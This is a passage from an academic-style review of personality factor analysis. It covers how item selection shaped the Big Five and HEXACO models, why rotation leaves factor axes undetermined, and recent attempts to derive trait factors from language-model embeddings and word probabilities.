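The two results are compatible, probably because averaging items into facet scores removes the narrow clusters and leaves what the facets have in common. By the formula, eight items that correlate at 0.5 with each other and with nothing else have an eigenvalue of 4.5, easily enough for a factor. Once a researcher averages them into one facet score, they count as a single variable, which can't form a factor by itself. The test was designed with six facets for each of five dimensions, so finding five factors in the facet scores is weak evidence that there are five, as with Goldberg's 100 adjectives.

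### How a sixth factor stayed hidden

Honesty is the best-documented case of a trait that early researchers missed partly because of the items they chose. For *On the Curious History of the Big Six*, ten judges rated how relevant adjectives are to morality. The paper traces how the English and German studies up to 1993 treated the adjectives rated most relevant. It concludes that the item selections behind the Big Five partly or entirely left out words about morality, integrity and honesty, which made a sixth factor harder to find.

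Researchers can exclude moral words without intending to. Many followed Allport and Odbert in removing words that mainly evaluate a person, and it is hard to call someone dishonest or greedy without evaluating them. Judges in Saucier's 1997 study put even standard words for agreeableness under social evaluation more often than under disposition. A rule against evaluative words will therefore remove more words about how people treat each other than words about, for example, how talkative they are.

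Cattell's list is an extreme example of this effect. By Peabody and Goldberg's count, only one of his 35 variables corresponded to any of their three pairs for honesty, morality and fairness. One variable isn't enough to form a factor, so Tupes and Christal couldn't have found an honesty factor in their eight samples, whatever the people in them were like. Neither could Norman with his twenty scales.

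Later English pools did contain moral words, but when few factors were extracted, these words could still be grouped with other traits. When Saucier extracted three factors from the broad dispositions, "honest", "trustworthy", "ethical" and "truthful" loaded on the one that resembled conscientiousness, alongside "practical" and "prompt".

Researchers first noticed the sixth factor in studies of languages other than English. In a 1994 study of Hungarian adjectives by Zsófia Szirmák and Boele de Raad, the fifth factor was integrity, and a factor for intellect appeared only when they rotated six factors. Studies of Italian and French then produced similar sets of six. In 2004, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues brought together eight studies in seven languages: Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish. In *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*,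 Saucier (2009) tabulated the words that recurred on the new factor. "Honest" appeared in six of the eight studies, "sincere" and "hypocritical" in five, and "greedy" and "conceited" in four. He also notes that many datasets that had seemed to confirm the Big Five produced these six factors when researchers extracted one more factor.

This agreement is impressive for studies that began from separate dictionaries, but somewhat less so than it looks. Saucier points out that Ashton and colleagues included only studies already known to show the six-factor pattern.

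Lee and Ashton's six-factor model, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility to the Big Five and divides some of the other content differently. HEXACO places patience and a hot temper under agreeableness, while the Big Five places much of this content under emotional stability. HEXACO's emotionality factor includes sentimentality but not anger. A person's agreeableness score can therefore differ between the two models even if they answer consistently.

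### All 1,710 adjectives at once

In 2004, Ashton, Lee and Goldberg published the large-pool test that English still lacked, using the 1,710 adjectives from which Goldberg had earlier obtained five factors. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025), which repeated the study with AI agents, describes the original. In it, 200 women and 110 men from the United States and Australia rated how accurately each adjective described them on a nine-point scale. Ashton, Lee and Goldberg ipsatised the answers, extracted the factors and rotated them with varimax, a standard method that keeps factors uncorrelated. They reported that rotations that let the factors correlate gave very similar results.

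Five factors accounted for 18.56% of the variance and six for 20.16%. These percentages are low mainly because single adjectives correlate only weakly with one another, and the highest loading in the six-factor solution was only 0.66. The six factors resembled those from the other languages, including one for honesty and humility. The researchers also looked at a seventh factor, which they interpreted as religiosity, so the list evidently has enough words about religion to form a group.

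The sixth factor added 1.6 percentage points to the variance explained, which in a pool of 1,710 items equals the variance of about 27 adjectives. In random answers from 310 people, the largest factor would have the variance of only about 11 adjectives, so the sixth factor is unlikely to be a product of chance. But six isn't necessarily the right number, because many small factors in a large pool pass this test. Saucier's parallel analysis of his 1997 data indicated as many as 30 factors.

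Goldberg merged the adjectives into 75 category scores before his analysis, whereas the 2004 study analyzed each adjective separately. Merging lowers $k$ in the formula, especially for traits with many synonyms. If the words for honesty fall into one or two categories, they contribute only one or two scores, which is too few to form a large factor. The analyses probably differ in other ways too, but this difference means that researchers can influence the factors by how they combine items, even after agreeing on a word list.

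### Wider pools in seven languages

The studies behind HEXACO had mostly used narrow pools of trait words. In his 2009 paper, Saucier asked whether the six factors also appeared in studies that included evaluative and mood words. He found eight such studies, two in English and one each in Chinese, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish. He took a seven-factor solution from each, listed typical words for every factor in each rival model, and checked which of the seven factors those words loaded on.

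A model could fail because all the words for one of its factors were missing from the results, or because some of them appeared on the wrong factor. Big Five factors were missing 18% of the time, and 25% of the model's words were on the wrong factor. For the narrow-pool six-factor model, the figures were 6% and 14%. When Saucier allowed a Big Five trait to split in two, which seems fair in a seven-factor solution, the Big Five's rate of misplaced words fell to 15%, close to the six-factor model's 14%. The Big Five's main weakness was its missing factors, most often intellect. It did well in the Turkish study and in one of the English studies.

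Honesty appeared less consistently than these averages suggest. It was missing from the Spanish study and both English ones, while the other five factors appeared in every study. When Saucier looked for the pattern most common to the eight studies, he again found six factors, but a factor of extreme negative words, such as "cruel", "corrupt" and "wicked", replaced honesty. In a sample of 520 American adults, scores on this factor and on honesty-humility had a correlation of 0.55 in absolute value. Saucier regards them as two versions of one dimension, and their content does overlap, but the correlation is also consistent with a wide pool and a narrow pool each producing its own sixth factor.

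Saucier also compared how well the models predicted twelve outcomes in 440 adults. The wide-pool six accounted for 12.1% of the variance on average and the Big Five for 8.2%. The six had a small advantage because they used 47 items rather than 40 and included one more predictor. Most of the outcomes concerned mental health, drinking or breaking the law, where words such as "corrupt" and "depressed" can improve prediction most. The gap could be smaller for outcomes such as school grades.

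### What survives a change of items

Defenders of the Big Five can cite evidence that several of its factors don't depend on the pool of items. In his 1997 review of studies in nine languages, Saucier found factors for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in every language, whatever rule the researchers had used to select words, and emotional stability in most. The fifth factor varied between languages. In German, Czech and English it was intellect, probably because those pools included words for abilities. In Dutch it emphasised being critical and rebellious, and in Italian being unconventional.

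These studies are stronger evidence than translations of an English questionnaire, because each one started from the vocabulary of the language being studied. A translated questionnaire keeps the items chosen for English. If it gives the same five factors in Korean, those items group the same way in Korean, but Korean speakers might distinguish other traits that none of the items cover.

The factors also recur across different kinds of rating. Peabody and Goldberg compared 17 of their own and other researchers' datasets, including self-ratings, ratings of friends and judgements about the meanings of words. They could identify some version of the Big Five in all of them. In their own data, average congruence for the same factor ranged from almost 0.90 for conscientiousness to about 0.60 for emotional stability.

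Factor structures from different languages agree less closely than textbooks sometimes imply. Saucier reports an average congruence of about 0.75 for both five-factor and six-factor structures, which is below the usual threshold of 0.85 for fair similarity and gives the Big Five no advantage over the six-factor model. The comparison is difficult because typically only about 30% of the words in one study have a counterpart in another, and poor matches between words lower the coefficient.

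Treating the solutions as levels of detail resolves part of the dispute over the number of factors. *One- Through Six-Component Solutions from Ratings on Familiar English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* used 559 people's self-ratings on 449 words. The first component mainly separated desirable from undesirable qualities, the two- and three-component solutions matched dimensions found in cross-language research, and emotional stability first appeared in the four-component solution. Saucier and Goldberg, who had both done much to establish the Big Five, recommended comparing it with models of one, two, three and seven factors, and with a different set of five factors found in Italian and Hungarian.

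The factors are still not arbitrary. In the formula at the start of this section, the researcher chooses $k$, but $r$ comes from the respondents. A test author can make conscientiousness look large or small by adding or removing items, and can hide it by leaving them all out. But the choice of items doesn't change whether punctual people tend to be tidy, and including both "punctual" and "talkative" doesn't make them correlate. The effects of selection are also fairly predictable. Saucier expected additional factors when he added evaluative words, and he found them.

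Still, the correlation $r$ depends on who is being described. In Peabody and Goldberg's data, the pairs related to agreeableness correlated at 0.29 on average when the analysis covered only liked people or only disliked people, and at 0.59 when it covered both.

### What a representative pool would require

The number and size of factors can only be generalized beyond one questionnaire if the researcher can define the population that the items sample. Saucier argues that this is nearly impossible for questionnaire statements, because the number of possible statements is unlimited. Common single words are a limited population, so researchers can sample them fairly.

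Even then the method of sampling matters. In 1987, Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller took the first suitable adjective from each of several hundred randomly chosen dictionary pages and found seven factors. But this method picks up too few of the many familiar English descriptions that begin with "un-" or "self-", because they are crowded onto a few pages. It also picks up words that hardly anyone uses, such as "tenebrous".

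Saucier's own procedure is a better model. It starts with descriptions of every kind and keeps those that ordinary speakers rate as most familiar. Independent judges then classify the words, so that anyone can repeat the analysis without the words for moods or evaluations and see what changes. Familiarity was a fairly reproducible criterion, since more than 80% of the 500 words that students rated most familiar were also in the local residents' top 500. The pool should have several hundred words, and the researcher should report solutions with different numbers of factors instead of only a preferred one. For another language, the procedure has to start again from that language's dictionary.

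*Personality Trait Descriptors* (2022) now provides much of the raw material for English. The dataset contains 2,818 adjectives, including all 1,710 of Goldberg's, and records how widely known each one is in a large, roughly representative sample of US adults.

Such a pool would represent the vocabulary, but a trait can matter a great deal even if few words describe it. English, for example, has few common trait adjectives for emotional stability. Peabody and Goldberg point out that anyone who wants a larger factor needs some other reason to add items, such as words for temporary states. A clinician would probably want to add them, because a few common adjectives provide little basis for measuring anxiety and depression.

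## Why the data do not fix the factor axes

Once a researcher has chosen the items, the respondents and the number of factors, the correlations fix the positions of the items relative to one another, much as a table of distances fixes the relative positions of towns. They do not fix the directions of the factor axes, which the researcher has to choose.

### Different factors, identical correlations

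For uncorrelated factors, the summed products of loadings that give the model's correlations are the off-diagonal entries of $\Lambda\Lambda'$, where $\Lambda'$ is the table of loadings with its rows and columns swapped. To rotate the factors, the researcher multiplies $\Lambda$ by a matrix $T$. If $T$ is orthogonal, which means that $TT'$ is the identity matrix, the axes turn together and stay at right angles. The new loadings then give

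$$(\Lambda T)(\Lambda T)' = \Lambda TT'\Lambda' = \Lambda\Lambda'$$

so every correlation is the same as before. The respondents' standings on the factors change from $f$ to $T'f$, which exactly offsets the change in the loadings, because $(\Lambda T)(T'f) = \Lambda f$. The error terms stay as they were. With a larger sample the researcher could estimate $\Lambda\Lambda'$ more precisely, but would be no closer to knowing which $T$ to use.

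Here is a small invented example. The right half of the table comes from turning the axes in the left half by 45 degrees.

| Item | General factor | Contrast | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Talkative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Kind | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Gentle | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |

On the left, all four items load positively on the first factor, which a researcher might call "making a good impression". The second factor contrasts bold and talkative people with kind and gentle ones. Most psychologists would immediately recognise the two factors on the right.

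Both halves give the same correlations between items. For bold and talkative, the left half gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60, and the right half gives 0.85 × 0.71 = 0.60. Kind and gentle also correlate at 0.60 in both halves, and the other four pairs correlate at 0. In both halves, the factors explain 72% of the variance in bold and in kind, and 50% in talkative and in gentle.

The two halves do suggest different explanations for why bold and kind are uncorrelated. On the right, they belong to separate traits. On the left, they share a general factor but lie at opposite ends of the contrast, and the two effects cancel out. A person who is one standard deviation above average in both extraversion and agreeableness is 1.41 standard deviations above average on the general factor and exactly average on the contrast.

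Nor do the axes have to stay at right angles. In an oblique rotation, the researcher multiplies $\Lambda$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and allows the factors to correlate. If $\Phi = M^{-1}(M^{-1})'$ is the table of correlations between the new factors, then

$$(\Lambda M)\,\Phi\,(\Lambda M)' = \Lambda\Lambda'$$

The columns of $M$ have to be scaled so that each new factor has a variance of 1. In the example, one could keep extraversion and replace agreeableness with outgoing warmth, a factor that correlates with extraversion at 0.5. "Kind" then loads 0.98 on outgoing warmth and −0.49 on extraversion. These loadings describe kindness awkwardly, but they reproduce the same six correlations.

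### How a rotation method picks the axes

To choose among these solutions, the researcher needs a rule that doesn't come from the correlations. Thurstone proposed one, called simple structure, in the 1930s. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reproduce his five conditions, which amount to many zeros in the table of loadings and few items that load on two factors. When the conditions hold, most points in a plot of the loadings on any two factors lie near the origin or along two streaks running out from it. Thurstone turned the axes by hand on such plots until they ran along the streaks.

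Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, replaces this judgement with a formula. For $p$ items, the computer looks for the orthogonal rotation with the highest value of

$$V = \sum_j \left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \lambda_{ij}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \lambda_{ij}^2\right)^2\right]$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is the loading of item $i$ on factor $j$. The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor. It is large when a few items load strongly on the factor and the rest hardly load on it at all. In the example, $V$ is 0.006 for the general factor and the contrast. It is 0.198 for extraversion and agreeableness, the highest value at any angle, so varimax gives the familiar pair.

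Varimax factors are always uncorrelated, because the method tries only rotations that keep the axes at right angles. Suppose that people who are bold and talkative also tend to be kind and gentle, so that the best axes through the two clusters correlate at 0.3. Varimax would place each axis slightly outside its cluster, so that "bold" loads 0.84 on extraversion and 0.13 on agreeableness. The relationship between the two traits would show up only as small secondary loadings, which are easy to overlook.

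Oblique methods such as oblimin also favour simple structure, mainly by penalising items that load on two factors, but they let each axis turn separately. They would run the axes through the two clusters and give the correlation of 0.3. The researcher usually has to choose a setting that affects how strongly the factors may correlate, so the 0.3 also depends partly on the method.

In practice the two approaches often nearly agree. When Peabody and Goldberg compared them on scores for Norman's 75 categories of adjectives, people's factor scores from varimax and oblimin correlated at 0.99 or higher. This suggests that the Big Five don't depend on keeping the axes at right angles. But both methods search for simple structure, so their agreement can't show that simple structure is the right criterion.

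### Uncertainty about scores and about the number of factors

Factor-score indeterminacy is a separate problem that is easily confused with rotation. Even if the loadings were fixed, the answers would not determine each respondent's exact factor scores. The model has an error term for every item as well as the factors, so there are more unknowns than answers, and many different sets of factor scores fit the answers perfectly.

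The size of this problem depends on the items. The best estimate of extraversion from "bold" and "talkative" alone correlates at 0.88 with the factor itself. If $\rho$ is this correlation, the correlation between two sets of scores that both fit the model can be as low as $2\rho^2 - 1$, which here is 0.56. With ten items like "talkative", the minimum rises to 0.82. A test author can therefore reduce this uncertainty by adding good items, but $TT'$ cancels however many items there are. Averaging the answers gives everyone a definite score, but that score is still an imperfect estimate of the factor.

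Researchers can compare how well five-factor and six-factor solutions fit the data, because the two generally imply different correlations, but two rotations of the same five factors fit equally well by definition.

### The largest factors on other axes

Peabody and Goldberg tried other axes on real data. They started from varimax loadings for their 57 pairs of opposites, averaged over seven datasets, and deliberately rotated the three largest factors. One new axis was general evaluation, which runs from undesirable to desirable. The others were meant to describe people without judging them: tight versus loose, which concerns control of one's impulses, and assertive versus unassertive. These are four of their pairs on both sets of axes:

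| Pair | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Evaluation | Tight vs loose | Assertive vs unassertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold–timid | 0.73 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.22 | 0.68 |
| Talkative–silent | 0.58 | 0.27 | −0.21 | 0.26 | −0.48 | 0.40 |
| Warm–cold | 0.16 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.18 |
| Thorough–careless | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.58 | −0.07 |

For each pair, the squared loadings add up to almost the same total on either set of axes. For thorough–careless, both totals are 0.58. The products of two pairs' loadings, which add up to the correlation between the pairs, also match. On the first set, warmth and thoroughness are nearly unrelated because they belong to different factors. On the second, both are desirable, which adds 0.25 to their correlation, but warm people are on the loose side and thorough people on the tight side, which subtracts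 0.29. The total is −0.03 on both sets.

Both sets of axes have uses. Every Big Five factor mixes description with judgement, so someone with a high agreeableness score may be easygoing with others or may just be making a good impression. Putting evaluation on its own axis separates the two, which helps researchers who study how people judge each other. It also leaves two descriptive dimensions, which fit on a flat diagram. The disadvantage is that most single words then load on two or three factors. For example, "thorough" clearly belongs to conscientiousness in the Big Five, but on the other axes it is a mixture of desirable and tight.

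On the two descriptive axes, many of the pairs form a ring instead of separate clusters, so some of the usual factors are harder to place than others. The pairs for conscientiousness and impulse control, from "discreet" to "hard-working", cover an arc of 67 degrees with clear gaps at both ends, so Peabody and Goldberg could locate that factor consistently. The pairs for extraversion and agreeableness spread almost continuously over 207 degrees, with no obvious place to divide them.

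For example, when students rated real people, the pair sociable–unsociable correlated at 0.36 with bold–timid and 0.31 with warm–cold, so it could belong to either factor. When judges rated the meanings of the words, its correlation was 0.84 with warm–cold and only 0.18 with bold–timid. Both factor axes moved along with pairs such as this one. Peabody and Goldberg add that a researcher who keeps only the purest items for each factor, as Norman did, will never notice the alternative axes, because this selection removes the items that lie between the factors.

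### Factors above the Big Five

Many researchers used varimax to find the Big Five, but people's scores on the resulting questionnaires correlate, as DeYoung and colleagues (2002) note. In 1997, Digman collected the correlations between Big Five scores from 14 studies, some using self-ratings and some using observer ratings, and factor-analysed them. He found two higher-order factors. Alpha combined agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and Beta combined extraversion and openness. Digman suggested that Alpha reflects socialisation and Beta personal growth. Other psychologists later renamed them stability and plasticity.

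Digman could not have found higher-order factors using the original varimax factors, because varimax sets the correlations between factors to zero. He argued that the Big Five had looked independent largely because of this method. That is a fair criticism of citing varimax as evidence of independence, but scores can be correlated for reasons other than a shared higher-order trait.

Another possible cause is that people who want to look good describe themselves as kind, reliable and calm. *When personality psychologists are high* (2019), a critical blog post on higher-order factors, cites a 2006 study by Colin DeYoung that compared ratings from different sources and found strong evidence of this bias. The post also reports that some correlations between sources were consistent with the higher-order model. These are harder to attribute to bias, because one rater's wish to make a good impression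 can't fully explain a correlation between a person's own rating of their agreeableness and a friend's rating of their conscientiousness.

Other critics, including supporters of both the Big Five and HEXACO, attribute correlations between broad trait scores to narrow traits that combine two broad ones. Interpersonal warmth, for example, involves both extraversion and agreeableness, so including warmth items on either scale will make the two scores correlate even if the broad traits are independent.

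Digman's analysis also has technical problems. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalysed his 14 correlation matrices with what it calls more appropriate methods, and in almost all of them the two-factor model fitted poorly or produced improper solutions, such as a negative variance. Part of the reason may be that Beta has only two traits. If Alpha and Beta are nearly uncorrelated, the single correlation between extraversion and openness can't determine two loadings. Costa and McCrae also failed to reproduce Digman's factors across three questionnaires. On two of them, conscientiousness grouped with extraversion and openness. So the traits are probably not independent, but the evidence for these two factors is mixed.

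### Whether any axes are the true ones

Some critics conclude from this that it makes no sense to ask which dimensions of personality are real. Every rotation implies the same correlations, so correlations can't be evidence for one rotation over another. A psychologist can restate any description of a person's extraversion and agreeableness in terms of the general factor and the contrast without losing information. On this view, asking which pair is real is like asking whether a ship is really travelling north-east or really travelling north and east at once. Rohe and Zeng quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who asked how anyone could interpret factors that can be rotated without consequences.

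The first half of this argument is the derivation above, which nobody disputes. The second half also assumes that no evidence besides the correlations could distinguish the axes. Defenders of particular axes have offered several kinds of such evidence, of varying quality.

#### Simple structure

Thurstone answered that simple structure is too unlikely to occur by accident. If the items cluster along a few lines, and placing the axes along those lines makes most loadings zero or close to it, it seems perverse to put the axes anywhere else.

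This answer is better the more clearly the items form clusters, which researchers can test. Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, compared simple structure with a circumplex, in which the items are spread evenly around a circle and all rotations are equally good. One of their tests rotates the axes a few degrees at a time, adds up how unequal each item's squared loadings are at each step, and checks whether the total changes. In 384 simulated datasets, this was one of four tests that could distinguish a circumplex from clusters.

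In the four-item example, the total is 0 with the general factor and the contrast and 0.77 with extraversion and agreeableness, so one rotation is strongly preferred. We can add four equally good items halfway between the clusters. Two, like "cheerful", combine extraversion with agreeableness, and two, like "domineering", combine extraversion with disagreeableness. The total and the varimax formula then each have exactly the same value at every angle. The people have not changed, so the preferred rotation came from the choice of items.

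Simple structure can therefore favour one set of axes, but only if the items sample the domain fairly. On Peabody and Goldberg's 57 pairs, simple structure supports the position of the conscientiousness axis better than it supports the division between extraversion and agreeableness.

Rohe and Zeng give a more technical version of this reply. Correlations omit the shape of the answers' distribution. If the factors are independent and normally distributed, a plot of people's scores on two of them is a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. By Maxwell's theorem, independent variables form a round cloud only if they are normal. If most people are instead close to average on each trait and a few are extreme, the cloud has arms that show where the axes belong.

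Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the axes when the factors are independent and leptokurtic (heavier-tailed than a normal distribution). They illustrate the method with the words in 300,000 New York Times articles, where the arms are easy to see, probably because most articles are unrelated to most topics.

Personality traits are a less promising case because most people have a moderate amount of each trait rather than none, and trait scores are usually fairly close to normally distributed. Kurtosis, the usual measure of tail weight, is 3 for a normal distribution. If two independent traits each have a kurtosis of 6, turning the axes by 45 degrees lowers it to 4.5, a drop that is easy to detect in a large sample. If each has a kurtosis of 3.2, the same turn lowers it only to 3.1. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives a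 sample size that is enough to recover the rotation. Very close to normality, this sample size roughly quadruples each time the kurtosis's excess over 3 halves. The traits also have to be independent, which Digman and others doubt.

The same theorem can apply to the loadings instead of the people, which is closer to what Thurstone had in mind. A table of loadings that is mostly zeros has the heavy tails that varimax needs. But the test author has a lot of control over the number of zeros.

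#### Replication

The same Big Five factors keep appearing in new samples, as their defenders often point out. This is good evidence that the correlations are stable, but it does little to support the choice of axes. Researchers usually apply the same rotation rule each time, and any other set of axes calculated from the same loadings would recur just as reliably. For example, Peabody and Goldberg derived evaluation and the two descriptive dimensions from three of the factors, and these dimensions are just as replicable as those factors.

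Comparing groups that differ can help us choose between pairs of axes, an idea that Cattell developed in the 1940s. Suppose that the variance of extraversion is twice as large in a second group, while the variance of agreeableness is the same and the items work the same way. The covariance of bold and talkative doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, and that of kind and gentle stays at 0.6. Extraversion and agreeableness are uncorrelated in both groups, but the general factor and the contrast are uncorrelated only in the first group and correlate at 0.33 in the second. If we assume that the real causes are independent in both groups, only the extraversion and agreeableness axes meet that assumption.

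Peabody and Goldberg's data allow a rough comparison of this kind, because their students rated one person they liked and one they didn't. If the two kinds of people differed along the evaluation axis, they should have differed about as much in conscientiousness as in agreeableness, because the items for both load on evaluation to a similar extent. But the average gap on the nine-point scale was more than 3 points for the agreeableness pairs and only 1.2 for conscientiousness. Liking someone seems to depend much more on agreeableness than on desirable qualities in general. However, the students chose these people by how much they liked them, and an employer comparing good and bad workers might find the largest gap in conscientiousness.

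#### Prediction

The Big Five predict outcomes such as divorce and occupational success, but a regression that includes all the factors predicts exactly as well after any rotation. Predictive success therefore does not favor these axes over rotated ones, although some psychologists treat it as evidence that the dimensions are real. For example, if sales performance correlates at 0.40 with extraversion and 0 with agreeableness, it correlates at 0.28 with both the general factor and the contrast, and each pair accounts for 16% of the variance.

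The extraversion axis gives a simpler account of sales performance, because only one factor matters. If dozens of unrelated outcomes each depended on a single Big Five trait, that would be some reason to prefer the Big Five axes. But many outcomes probably depend on mixtures of traits. Popularity, for example, probably depends on both extraversion and agreeableness, in which case the general factor gives the simpler account.

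#### Genes and other causes

Genes account for about half of the variation in each Big Five trait, but this doesn't fix the axes either. If extraversion and agreeableness are each 50% heritable and have no genes in common, the general factor and the contrast are also 50% heritable.

The data would be more informative if genes influenced the two traits unequally. Suppose extraversion were 70% heritable and agreeableness 30%, with separate genes and separate environmental causes. The general factor and the contrast would then each be 50% heritable, with a genetic correlation of 0.4 between them and an environmental correlation of −0.4 that exactly cancels it. A geneticist who found this coincidence would have good reason to doubt that these were the right axes.

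An experiment could supply the same kind of evidence. If some treatment made people bolder and more talkative but no less kind or gentle, extraversion would describe its effect in one number. On the other axes, the treatment would have to raise the general factor and the contrast by exactly the same amount. One treatment would prove little, since another might make people both bolder and kinder. But if many different treatments, genes and life events all acted along the same few lines, those lines would be the best candidates for the real dimensions.

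DeYoung and colleagues have made such a proposal for the higher-order factors, linking stability to the brain's serotonin system and plasticity to its dopamine system. Confirming these links would support their axes in a way that no factor analysis of questionnaires could. The hypothesis is still speculative, and both systems affect many other things, including sleep and movement.

Alternatively, personality may have no such lines. Thousands of genes and experiences may each affect boldness, talkativeness, kindness and gentleness in slightly different proportions. Their combined effects could still produce stable correlations and roughly normally distributed traits, and five factors could summarise those traits well. Psychologists would then have to choose the axes for convenience.

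## Factors recovered from word meanings without respondents

Every factor analysis described so far used people's ratings of themselves or someone else. But the factor model needs only a table of correlations, and a language model can supply one without anyone taking a test. The language model represents each word or sentence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists during training, so the list for "talkative" should be closer to the one for "chatty" than to the one for "punctual".

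To get correlations, a researcher puts each trait word's list of numbers in its own column. Two words correlate if their numbers are high and low in the same rows. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the six respondents in the toy table, except that each row is a position in the model's lists rather than a person.

### From one sentence to three factors

Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, applied this idea to the 435 familiar adjectives for which Saucier and Goldberg had collected ratings, so they could compare the two sources word by word. They used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that can fill in missing words. They put each adjective into the same sentence, which for "talkative" was "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and talkative personality." A single blank would have favoured short, common words, because the model splits longer ones into pieces. For each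 blank the model computes 1,024 numbers, which it normally uses to predict the missing text. Cutler and Condon averaged the two sets of numbers and entered the result as the column for "talkative".

After 435 such sentences, Cutler and Condon had a table with 1,024 rows. Saucier and Goldberg's table had 899 rows, one for each self-rating or peer rating. Cutler and Condon then correlated every pair of columns in their own table and extracted principal components.

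The numbers come from the blanks, not from the adjective itself, so they reflect which other words the model predicts for a talkative person. Two adjectives correlate if the model predicts similar words for the people they describe. This happens with synonyms, but probably also with adjectives linked by common beliefs about people, such as that generous people are usually sincere.

The correlations had the same sign as in the ratings for 75% of the 94,395 word pairs, and most of the disagreements involved pairs that barely correlated in the ratings. The first three unrotated components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with those from the ratings, so only the first reached the usual threshold of 0.85 for fair similarity. Words such as "amiable" and "generous" loaded on the first component. The second contrasted "impetuous" with "reserved", and the third contrasted "exacting" with "lax".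 The three components resemble agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness.

Neuroticism and openness were poorly recovered. The fourth component mixed "emotional" and "melancholic" with "philosophical" and "complex", and only seven of the 435 words had their highest loading on the fifth. Varimax rotation didn't recover the two missing traits either.

The first three components mostly reappeared when the procedure changed. They appeared with word lists ranging from 83 to 17,913 terms, and with seven of eight versions of the sentence, including one about in-laws and one about an arch-enemy. The choice of language model mattered more. Of the 18 that Cutler and Condon tried, the large general-purpose models came closest to the ratings, while one built to detect toxic comments produced a single factor. None of the 18 produced a separate component for neuroticism or openness.

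In a side test that used a multilingual model and the adjectives in both English and Spanish, the first component separated the two languages. A component can reflect any difference between words that the model encodes, even one unrelated to personality.

### Five factors from the probabilities of words

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, did find five factors, using a different kind of table. Its rows were 208 short personal stories, and its columns were Goldberg's 100 marker adjectives. They gave a language model each story, asked for one adjective describing the author, and recorded the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each of the 100. Because common words get higher probabilities whatever the story is about, the researchers subtracted each adjective's average logarithm before looking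 for factors. This average was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious".

They then applied singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table $X$ as a product of three others:

$$X = U\Sigma V'$$

$V$ contains the weight of each adjective on each component, $U$ contains the position of each story, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the components' sizes, $\sigma_j$. Every column here has a mean of zero, so the components are the same as those from a principal component analysis of the covariances. Component $j$ accounts for a share $\sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ of the variance.

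The first five components accounted for 74.3% of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched them to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness, in that order. A story's sign on a component, positive or negative, agreed with the author's label for the matching trait 73% to 90% of the time.

The "authors", however, were characters that GPT-4 had played. Another research team had told it to write as people with each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low Big Five traits. The adjectives were Big Five markers too, so both the rows and the columns contained the five dimensions before the analysis began. Norman's twenty scales had a weaker form of the same problem, because Norman didn't choose his respondents by their Big Five scores.

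The result shows that one model can recognise traits that another model has written into a story, even though the dataset left out stories that named the traits openly. It provides little evidence of how many dimensions the model would use to describe people in general. The one-to-one match is also rather loose. Of the 20 adjectives with the most extreme weights on the openness component, only four are openness words, and "anxious" has the largest weight.

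### Why another study found no traits

Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, started from a much wider pool, the 2,818 adjectives in the Personality Trait Descriptors dataset, and found nothing like the Big Five. They computed an embedding for each adjective and sorted them into six groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is closest to the centre of its own group. The most cohesive group included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", which are all unflattering and start with a negative prefix but don't describe one trait. When they sorted the 300 IPIP-NEO statements into five groups, they could match groups to four of the Big Five, but not to extraversion.

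The three studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| Study | Words | Source of similarity | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Condon | 435 familiar adjectives | Words the model predicts alongside each adjective | Principal components | Three factors similar to those in ratings |
| Suh and colleagues | 100 Big Five markers | Probability of each adjective after 208 stories | Singular value decomposition | Five components |
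| Bouguettaya and Stuart | 2,818 adjectives | Embedding of the adjective | K-means with six groups | Groups based on negativity and word form |

The length of the word list probably doesn't explain why the first and third studies differ, since Cutler and Condon still found their three components with almost 18,000 words. But choosing words to represent five traits does help an algorithm find five. In *Semantic Factor Analysis*, Müller (2026) reduced the embeddings of 50 Big Five marker adjectives to five components, then grouped the adjectives with k-means. Five was the best number of groups, but on average k-means put only 52% of the adjectives in the right group, and only 30% of those for agreeableness.

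The source of the similarities is a likelier explanation. A bare word's embedding reflects everything about how people use the word, and apparently its prefix too. Cutler and Condon took their numbers from the blanks in a sentence about personality, which probably filters out much of what is peculiar to the word.

Bouguettaya and Stuart's embedding model was also an odd choice for a test without theory. According to its model card, *mpnet-personality* was trained on the absolute values of the correlations between 200,000 pairs of personality items, so it already contains information from respondents. It is also meant to treat opposites such as "talkative" and "not talkative" as similar, whereas factor analysis normally relies on the contrast between them.

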